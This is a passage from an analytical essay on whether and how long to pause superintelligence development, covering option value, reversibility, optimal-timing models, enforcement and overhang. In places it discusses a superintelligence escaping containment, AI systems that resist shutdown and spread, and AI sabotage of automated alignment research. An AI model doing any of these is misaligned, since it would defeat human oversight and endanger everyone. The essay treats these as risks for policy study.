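In this model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as people become more confident. Adoption can need to be slower when a technology improves faster, because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 draft includes a numerical example with a 20 percent chance of disaster, in which half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. These figures aren't a timetable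 for superintelligence, because the model is about a technology spreading through an economy, and a single system that escaped could do its damage without anyone adopting it.

The model also assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed the same about land. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm is discovered only through use. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, with a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 a year. The first year of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But that year reveals whether the damage is real. People stop if it is and otherwise gain 1 in the second year, which adds 0.7 on average. The expected total over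 the two years is 0.5, so the regulator should encourage full use despite expecting a loss at first.

This works only if people can stop. If the first year's use were irreversible, full use would be worth −0.4 over the two years. Gans finds that limited use can still be worthwhile in some irreversible cases, because people learn from it while risking less.

Using AI is probably the best way to learn about harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which Gans mainly has in mind. But it is a terrible way to find out whether a superintelligence will escape, because the first clear evidence might be the escape itself. People would have to learn from weaker systems instead, and they could still do so during a pause on more capable models, as long as it allowed research on existing ones. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on businesses adopting AI, similarly distinguishes running a small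 pilot, which teaches a firm something, from merely waiting, which keeps its options open but builds no ability.

Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal about stronger systems by studying current models. But Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the value of s in the worked example is unknown. The economic theory does not determine s, and two people who agree on everything else could reasonably disagree about a pause because they disagree about s.

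### Which gains can people undo?

People must also still be able to pause when they decide to. Advances well short of superintelligence could remove that ability. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests asking whether an effect would fade if people stopped feeding it, and whether they could reverse it if they tried. By these two tests, the main kinds of capability gain run roughly as follows, from the most reversible to the least:

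| Gain | Would it fade? | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Yes, as they wear out | Fairly easily in known data centres, with difficulty elsewhere |
| Trained staff | Yes, over a generation | Slowly, by moving them to other work |
| Economic dependence | Not while the AI stays in use | Yes, at a high cost |
| Published methods | Hardly at all | Almost certainly not |
| Copied model weights | No | Only while a few people hold every copy |
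| Systems that resist shutdown | No, and they might spread | Perhaps if they are weak, but not an escaped superintelligence |

AI chips are physical objects that need a lot of electricity. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make virtually all the best chips. A government can find these buildings and shut them down. Smuggled chips and chips in secret military sites are harder to find, and Barnett thinks the spread of chips might be effectively irreversible if it goes far enough.

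Skills are easier to lose than people tend to assume. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people cannot fully write down. If design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, because a later programme would partly have to invent them again.

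MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from attempts to copy the first bombs, which they describe in a newspaper article (*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the first one. Making plutonium was a huge task in a country ruined by war, but the designers also had to develop the practical skills for themselves. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might still build a crude device fairly quickly.

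Training a large AI model also takes practical skill, so a long pause would probably make the work harder to resume. But AI looks harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. Fuchs could hand over only a description of a bomb, whereas a copied AI model is the finished product, and anyone with enough chips can run it. A model that could do AI research could also be stored for decades, preserving many of the skills that human researchers forgot in the meantime.

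Economic dependence is harder to reverse than a loss of skill because people have reasons to defend it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that language models in secondary schools, for example, might be impossible to withdraw even after they were clearly harming learning. Still, a country that relied on AI could train people and rebuild its older ways of working if it accepted several bad years.

Nobody can withdraw a published method. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Much of that progress is ideas that fit in a paper or a few pages of code, so very little of it would be lost if the people who thought of it were gone.

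Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are nearly as permanent. Those of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that once anyone can download a model's weights, nobody can roll back all the copies. It also estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. Even if the weights were secret, a government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to a rival that it had kept no copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. A pause that began after somebody had trained a dangerous model would therefore have to cover far more computers than one that began before.

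An AI system that resists shutdown is the only gain on the list that would act to prevent its own reversal. People might find and shut down a weak one, but even that could take a long time. The Conficker worm, malicious software from 2008 with no intelligence, was still infecting computers more than ten years later.

Permanence is a reason for caution about gains that people may come to regret, but not a reason to avoid something good, such as penicillin. The ranking suggests that people should be most careful before training or releasing a model that could be dangerous. Building a data centre is much easier to undo, so the asymmetry argument alone is a weaker reason to forbid it.

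### Could a pause become permanent?

Pausing also has irreversible effects. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. If someone dies during a pause from a disease that a superintelligence could have cured, building it later cannot save them. The worked example already includes such losses by cutting the gain from 100 to 90 for waiting, but it does not yet include the risk that the wait never ends.

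In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a brief moratorium might become a "de facto permaban", or that governments might keep extending it without ever making it formally permanent. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* notes that a delay counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later, so in either case waiting would no longer preserve the option to build.

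Let b be the chance that the pause becomes permanent, and count a permanent ban as 0, since nobody then gains or loses anything from superintelligence. If a pause that ends would reveal whether the system is safe, waiting is worth (1 − b) × 81. Building now is worth 40, so waiting is better only if b is below about 51 percent. If the tests would catch only half of unsafe systems, b must be below about 29 percent.

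These limits depend heavily on the size of the possible loss. If it were above 900 instead of 500, building now would have a negative expected value, and even a certain permanent ban would be better. This helps explain why people who think disaster is likely are often untroubled by a very long pause. For someone who thinks the risk is small and the benefits enormous, a permanent ban may be the worst realistic outcome.

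Bostrom thinks the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on the kind of pause. If the leading company stops by itself, its pause expires when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced international ban would work best, but it is also the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

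He also describes how a pause could go on forever without anyone intending it. People often give much more weight to what happens today than to anything later. Suppose a leader counts today's losses in full and everything from next year onwards at half. Launching a superintelligence imposes a risk that feels like an immediate loss of 60 and brings a benefit of 100 a year later. To this leader, launching today is worth −60 + 50 = −10, while launching next year is worth half of −60 + 100, or 20. The leader therefore decides to wait until next year, when the same calculation favours waiting another year.

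The launch could be postponed repeatedly even if every leader were perfectly consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always middle-aged and healthy, so they can wait another 20 years for a safer system. In 20 years they will be old and may want to launch at once, but by then other healthy, middle-aged people will have replaced them.

Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent endless postponement of this kind. He is more worried about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. His argument about competition is a good one, but competition also makes a pause harder to keep. Critics sometimes object both that a pause would soon collapse and that it would never end, and although either could happen, they cannot both be likely.

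Another reply is that each new generation of leaders could repeal a ban if they saw better evidence, whereas people could not vote to recall an escaped superintelligence. Many of those who want a halt also say they do not want it to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds, and rejects the idea that the choice is between now and never. This is reassuring about the motives of today's campaigners, but they won't be the people deciding whether to lift a ban in 2060. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration.

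### Enforcement and lost momentum

A pause could do lasting damage even if it ended. Bostrom worries that governments would create a strong control apparatus to enforce it, making the world more totalitarian. This objection affects the calculation more than the fear of a permanent ban does. Suppose a pause has a chance c of leaving behind a permanent tyranny as bad as losing control of a superintelligence, and otherwise goes perfectly. Its value is then 81 × (1 − c) − 500c, which drops below 40 once c is above about 7 percent.

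To enforce a pause under the scheme Barnett describes, states would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict some research. Inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. This would be a real intrusion on a small number of people, but far less oppressive than watching whole populations. Enforcement could become much more oppressive if better methods let people train dangerous models on ever smaller clusters, because inspectors would have to monitor those too. This is an argument for starting early, or for keeping the pause short. Building superintelligence could also help someone set up a tyranny, perhaps more easily than a pause would, so only the extra risk of tyranny from pausing should count against a pause.

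Other critics fear that a pause would end an investment boom that nobody could restart. Investors pay for data centres because they expect large profits. If governments halted development, lenders might pull out, companies might cancel chip orders, and engineers would find other jobs. Bostrom lists recession and general pessimism among the possible effects. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work gives this objection some support, since engineers would take their practical skills with them. After a 20-year pause, the people who restarted the work might never have trained a large model, which would make the work less safe as well as slower.

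However, most of what makes capability gains hard to undo also makes a pause easy to end. The published methods, the stored weights and the prospect of profit would all remain. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times, though it took years. Governments could also limit the loss of momentum by letting companies keep selling their existing models and by paying engineers to study them. Lost momentum therefore seems more likely to lengthen the delay than to make it permanent.

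Opponents of early regulation use option value too. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* argues that lawmakers should often wait to see where problems arise, because a premature law may be the wrong one. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) adds that regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect. It recommends that governments avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, so that they can act quickly if needed.

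This is good advice if the means of acting will still be there later. Barnett's list gives reasons to doubt that they will be, because even expert officials with broad powers could do little about a dangerous model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A government that is unsure whether it will ever want a pause should therefore look for measures that are easy to drop but hard to introduce late, such as a register of large chip clusters. Parliament could quickly abolish the register if nobody needed it, but a government that waited until the chips had scattered might never manage to compile one.

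## How long is a pause worth its cost?

In the worked example of option value, the harm from waiting was fixed, however long the wait lasted. The harm from a real pause grows every year, because people keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, and because some other catastrophe could happen in the meantime. The benefit of waiting is more time for safety research, which probably gets less productive once researchers have solved the easier problems. A pause should therefore end when another year would do more harm than good. Attempts to calculate the best length for a pause have produced answers from zero to several decades.

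### Surgery or Russian roulette?

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper in which Bostrom warns that a pause might become permanent. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. A patient with advanced coronary disease may have only months to live, and her daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps growing. A bypass operation could kill her, but if it works she gains many years. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom points out that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence.

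Bostrom asks only what would be best for people who are already alive, deliberately leaving out future generations to simplify the question. In a discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

His simplest model offers two choices, to launch a superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average. A safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at an average of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

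(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Most of Bostrom's later models discount future life by 3 percent a year. At that rate the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, and the limit drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent if life afterwards is no better than it is now. He also accepts that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

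The surgery comparison has a more basic weakness. A patient decides for herself, and the rest of the world carries on if she dies, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk together, including those who had refused. Bostrom's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) notes that the two give each person the same chance of dying, but that many people feel they should not count the same.

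### The best time to launch

People could also launch later. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate while people continue to die at their usual rate. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and

- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone;
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that probability (if it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g));
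- m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent;
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and each year falls to nine-tenths of what it was the year before. Then r is about 0.105, the expression in brackets is about 2.68, and the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk has dropped to about 19 percent.

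In the first year of delay, research removes about 5 percentage points of risk. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so only about 1.25 percent of people lose their chance of a very long life because of the delay. Waiting is clearly worth it. After 9.4 years, another year would remove only about 2 points of risk, and about 2 percent of people would lose that chance, so further delay would bring no net benefit.

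The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept at launch. If a launch today were 99 percent likely to kill everyone, they should wait 15.9 years and then launch, when the risk has fallen to the same 19 percent. If the risk were already below 19 percent, they should launch at once.

Bostrom tries several refinements, most of which change this case little. Discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens the delay to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 6.7 years. If people also value extra years less when they already expect to have many, it rises to 8.4 years.

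The speed of safety progress matters a lot more:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay from a starting risk of 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very fast progress in reducing risk favours an early launch because researchers soon finish the work. Very slow progress does too, because waiting loses more lives than it saves. If the risk falls by only 1 percent of its value each year, the first year of delay removes half a percentage point of risk but loses more than twice that in lives. Long delays make sense in between, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon.

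Slow progress can justify a long wait if disaster is almost certain. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 0.1 percent of its value each year, the best delay is 58 years. With no progress, people should launch at once if the risk is below 97 percent, and never if it is above. Two people who both think safety research is hopeless could therefore disagree about whether to launch, if their estimates of the risk fall on different sides of 97 percent.

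The best launch date also differs from person to person. On the same figures, a patient with a 20 percent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch at a risk of 50 percent, while someone young and healthy can wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who are more often old, sick or poor, would favour an earlier launch. But the young would have to face the same risk, and they have more years to lose.

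### A short pause at the end

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can look for its faults, adjust it, and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next 12 months, and then more slowly.

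On these figures, a pause of 3.6 months immediately after the system is ready would lower the risk by about 30 percent. A pause before that point would lower the risk by 10 percent a year, so it would have to last nearly three and a half years to achieve the same reduction, or almost a year for each month of the later pause.

In one scenario the system is five years away, and a launch today would carry a risk of 50 percent. Research lowers that to about 30 percent by the time the system is ready. The best plan is then to pause for another 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 15 percent. Across most of his scenarios the best pause lasts somewhere between a few months and a few years. (When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best length depends on their results.)

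Bostrom also considers what happens if people can choose how quickly to build the system, and finds that they should often hurry. If early safety research lowers the risk by only 5 percent a year, the best plan is to skip the five years, build the system immediately, and study it for 1.3 years before launching it. The risk at launch would be about 26 percent instead of 20 percent, but the launch would come five years sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. The label fits the advice to build the system quickly, but not the advice to take time before launching it.

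The case for pausing late assumes that people can safely contain the finished system. In the model, disaster can happen only at launch, however long researchers study the system in the laboratory beforehand. But a superintelligence might escape before launch, and in 2026 companies could not reliably keep much weaker models inside their test environments.

Suppose holding the system carries a hazard of 1 percent a month. In the scenario with a pause of 1.3 years, the chance of getting through both the pause and the launch would be about 72 percent, compared with 70 percent for launching immediately. The pause would lose almost all its benefit, even before counting the people who died during the wait. A pause of 3.6 months would still raise the chance to about 77 percent. So the state hazard of holding the system doesn't rule out a late pause, but it favours a short one.

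Pausing late also requires the leading developer to have time to spare. Bostrom puts its lead over rivals at a few months at most, so a pause of more than a year would probably need their agreement. But he worries that people would find a very early pause pointless and be less willing to pause again when it mattered. An early pause with an exemption for national security might also push the work into military programmes.

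*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a reason to pause earlier. More capable AI could help more people make biological weapons, and defences might not keep up. Each year spent waiting at a high level of capability would then be more dangerous than a year at a lower one. An early pause also avoids the need to guard a finished superintelligence. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends heavily on how well people can contain the system, a factor Bostrom's model leaves out.

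### Counting deaths and future generations

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, disagrees with Bostrom about how much is lost by waiting a year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, whereas Bostrom uses 2.5 percent. Carlsmith says he has not fully traced the difference, but thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by an important margin.

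Carlsmith does not redo the timing calculation, but the effect can be found by lowering only the death rate in Bostrom's formula, from 0.025 to 0.0075. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If safety progress is only 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting nearly 26 years.

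For a short pause, Carlsmith's annual death rate of 0.75 percent is much better than Bostrom's 2.5 percent, but neither is right for every length of pause. The figures differ mainly because the chance of dying rises with age. Bostrom gets his by spreading 40 remaining years of life evenly, which overstates how many people will die in the next few years. A constant 0.75 percent would give people another 133 years on average, which is far too many. The world's population is fairly young, and the death rate among those now alive will rise as they get older. If it had reached 1 percent by the launch, the best delay would be about 17 years.

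He also doubts that Bostrom describes what living people want. If a very long life mattered to them as much as the model implies, they would organise their lives around surviving until a safe launch, but hardly anyone does. Some suggest that anyone who does care that much could have their body frozen and hope for revival. Carlsmith replies that even a 50 percent chance of revival would at most halve the background risk of death, and he thinks the chance is well below that.

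His main objection is that future people count too, and he calls leaving them out "a morally glaring omission". If they count, a few decades' delay matters much less than whether humanity survives to have a good future. Waiting is still risky, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation first. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Delay is then worth continuing if each year of it removes at least about 0.1 percentage points of AI risk, if one counts humanity's survival, or about 1 percentage point, if one counts individual deaths. He thinks a pause could quite easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

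Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already worked out the timing on this basis. In his model people want to maximise the chance that humanity both survives the wait and gets through the launch. They should launch when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a successful launch has fallen to the background rate of extinction, δ. If safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate r, they should accept a risk of

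δ / (δ + r)

With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, this is about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, it takes about 38 years to get there. The same case therefore has three quite different answers:

| What people try to protect | Yearly loss while waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 9.4 years | 19% |
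| Lives of people now alive, with Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 38 years | 1% |

The 38-year figure depends on safety research keeping up the same pace throughout, which seems unlikely. If progress stopped after ten years, with the risk at about 17 percent, people would gain nothing by waiting longer.

Binder also found that people should always launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, if the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, because waiting forever would then mean certain extinction. In this model a permanent ban makes sense only if people can keep reducing the other risks towards zero. Carlsmith notes that campaigners sometimes want a pause to last until there is a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement that it is safe to continue. If the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, lowering it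 from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would take about 22 years. Humanity would face a background risk of about 2.2 percent over that time to remove 0.9 percentage points of AI risk. A very strict exit condition could therefore make extinction more likely, unless the background risk is much lower than Carlsmith thinks.

Governments and companies may want to launch sooner than would be best for humanity. A government that thought it had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, and cared only about its own survival, would launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique might therefore make a catastrophe more likely. A technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8 percent could make launching attractive to such a government while it was still far too dangerous for everyone else.

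### Is it wealth or longer life that people are waiting for?

Jones's model shows how much Bostrom's results depend on medicine. He asks how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra money comes to matter less to people as they get richer. If this happens slowly, they should accept a risk of about 35 percent, but on the assumptions he finds more convincing, only about 2 to 5 percent. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 3 to 7 percent, because there is a limit to how much better money can make one year of life.

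Longer life has no such limit in the model. If AI also cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk would rise to between 25 and 30 percent. So someone who expects superintelligence mainly to make people rich should be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all the later generations would live longer too. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlsmith, because Jones is comparing AI now with no AI at all. A ten-year pause would hardly reduce what later generations gain, while a failed launch would take everything from them. Jones accepts that delay may be best while people can still lower the risk. Houlden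 (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a code error in 2025, found that pausing was better than not pausing in some cases.

If medicine improved without superintelligent AI, fewer people would die during a pause, so a longer pause could be justified. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.1 years if the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as the system is ready. He thinks it might make sense to launch as late as 50 years from now if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 percent. Existing AI systems could help with medical research during a pause, but Bostrom does not expect a sudden fall in deaths because new drugs take years to test and distribute.

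### Does standing still make the world safer?

Other dangers continue during a pause on AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology in general usually makes an eventual catastrophe more likely. They first assume that all the danger is state hazard, which depends on the current level of technology. Suppose the next stage of development takes 50 years and carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, for a cumulative hazard of 0.1. Going through it twice as fast would halve the time spent at each level and reduce the total to 0.05. If people stopped halfway for good, the hazard would continue indefinitely and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

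Growth may also make people more careful. As they get richer, they value extra income less and their lives more, so they spend more on safety. Risk could then rise at first and fall later, in which case faster growth would make the safer period come sooner.

This is a good argument against freezing all technology at a dangerous level, but a much weaker one against pausing AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their first result applies only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. During a pause on more capable AI, scientists could still develop vaccines and better ways to detect new diseases, so the background risk could fall.

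The danger from building a superintelligence is also largely step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that if each new technology carries a fixed risk, reaching it sooner does not change the total risk. Stopping before the most dangerous steps can lower that total. In the newer version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. That conclusion is compatible with slowing one especially dangerous technology while the others continue to advance.

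A pause would look much worse if the background risk rose during it. Existing AI systems might help terrorists build weapons or make a war between great powers more likely, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented both. If the background risk were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1, the best delay in the case where humanity's survival is at stake would fall from 38 years to about 17. But a superintelligence would not remove these dangers immediately. Carlsmith expects that the years after a safe launch could still be quite dangerous, in which case delaying the launch would do less harm than Binder's model implies.

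### What should people do with the time?

All these calculations depend on r, the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. The rate would depend on what people did during the pause, and advocates of a pause disagree about that.

One way to use a pause is to leave alignment research to human experts. This would be the easiest option to supervise, since it can rely on systems that already exist. But Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow, and that they would need a very long pause if alignment is hard. A government could train and pay many more of them, but new researchers need years to become useful.

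Carlsmith would use the pause mainly to automate alignment research, so the rules would have to allow researchers access to fairly capable models and a lot of computing power. Researchers could also use these to make AI more capable, so inspectors would have a harder job than if governments shut everything down.

If automation raised safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's original case would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the apparent risk at launch from 19 percent to about 3. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that sabotage or unnoticed mistakes make all the AI's work worthless, leaving the risk at 50 percent. The true risk at launch would then average about 8 percent, which is still much lower than 19, though people would believe it was about 3. If the chance of worthless research were above about a third, the risk at launch would be higher with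 automation than with the slower human work.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people of present intelligence can solve alignment. They would use the pause to enhance human intelligence, and leave the problem to people smarter than any alive today. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to find enhancement methods that work and produce the enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of a biological brain. The enhanced people might also seek power for themselves, and everyone else would need some reason to trust them.

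A faster version would copy a human brain into a computer in enough detail to preserve the person's abilities and motives. Many copies could then work at high speed, as AIs doing research would, but with human values. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far away, though AI could speed up its development. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on it, so a large increase in effort might help a lot.

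Whether enhancement is worth the wait depends on whom people are trying to protect. In a hypothetical case with a starting risk of 50 percent, ordinary research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year from the start, while enhancement achieves nothing for 20 years and then halves the remaining risk every year. With Bostrom's death rate, a person alive today would have about a 64 percent chance of surviving a launch after ordinary research, but only about 53 percent after enhancement. For humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, enhancement does slightly better, at about 97 percent compared with 95 percent.

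These rates are illustrative, but the example shows why Yudkowsky and Soares can accept a wait that would be far too long for Bostrom's patient. The example also depends on the pause lasting 28 years. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a pause for several decades, which is one reason he prefers automated research. He also thinks people should pause at each new level of capability, for as long as the extra safety is worth the wait, instead of relying on a single long pause after which all restrictions end.

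## What builds up during a pause, and how long could it hold?

A pause of several decades would give safety researchers plenty of time. But unless governments intervened, factories would keep making chips, and researchers would keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer of them. Both trends would make cheating easier and could make the restart more abrupt. On present evidence, a pause that limits only large training runs might hold for one to a few years. To make a pause last for decades, governments would also have to limit research, which requires much more intrusive surveillance.

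### The jump at the end

Overhang is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and could produce a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. Suppose governments forbid companies to train anything more capable than their current models, but still let them buy chips and sell access to those models. The company from the earlier examples would probably keep buying chips, because its customers would want more access. On the day the pause ended, it could switch all those chips to training.

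*From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates three kinds of growth. Better hardware has multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Companies have also spent more on chips, and better methods have got more out of each chip. Together, the three multiply to a roughly tenfold gain each year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A pause might reduce spending, since investors would no longer expect better models, but chips would keep improving as long as people bought them.

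Suppose the company's computing power quadruples every year, and better methods halve the amount needed for a given result every eight months. After a two-year pause, the company has 16 times as much computing power, and each unit achieves as much as eight did before. It could then train a model with, in effect, 128 times the computing power of its last one. Without the pause, it would have reached that level through seven doublings, and its staff could have studied the models they built along the way. If the company went straight to the largest possible model after the pause, it would skip those intermediate models.

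Existing models would also need less computing power to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, the same chips could run about nine times as many copies of an AI researcher. An overhang can therefore build up in the number of AI researchers available as well as in the size of the next model.

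### How soon could a smaller developer catch up?

Someone who ignored the pause could use the better methods straight away. Carlsmith cites an estimate from 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a secret developer has a share s of the computing power that the leader used, and the leader stands still, the developer catches up after

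8 × log₂(1/s) months

The logarithm is the number of halvings needed to close the gap. With 10 percent of the leader's computing power, the developer needs 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. With 1 percent, it needs 6.6, or nearly four and a half years. These times assume that its supply of chips never grows. If the developer with 10 percent also doubled its supply every year, it would catch up in about 16 months.

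The eight-month figure describes the past, and most newer estimates are faster. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
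| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 times | 7 months | 14 months |

The range is so wide because the data are poor. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and models soon get nearly everything right on the tests researchers use to compare them. The review's author, who worked on several of the earlier estimates, admits that one of them wrongly assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

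MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff want governments to halt the development of superintelligence.) One reader objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Others could therefore easily match those models with far less. This is a good objection to treating 60 times as a general rate of progress. But a secret developer only has to match whatever the leader last built, and could close much of the gap quickly if the leader had been wasteful.

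A secret developer with access to the paused models might also copy them through distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, and some of that from distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 percent of the computing power. Distillation would help the developer much less in surpassing the paused models, because it would have no better model to learn from.

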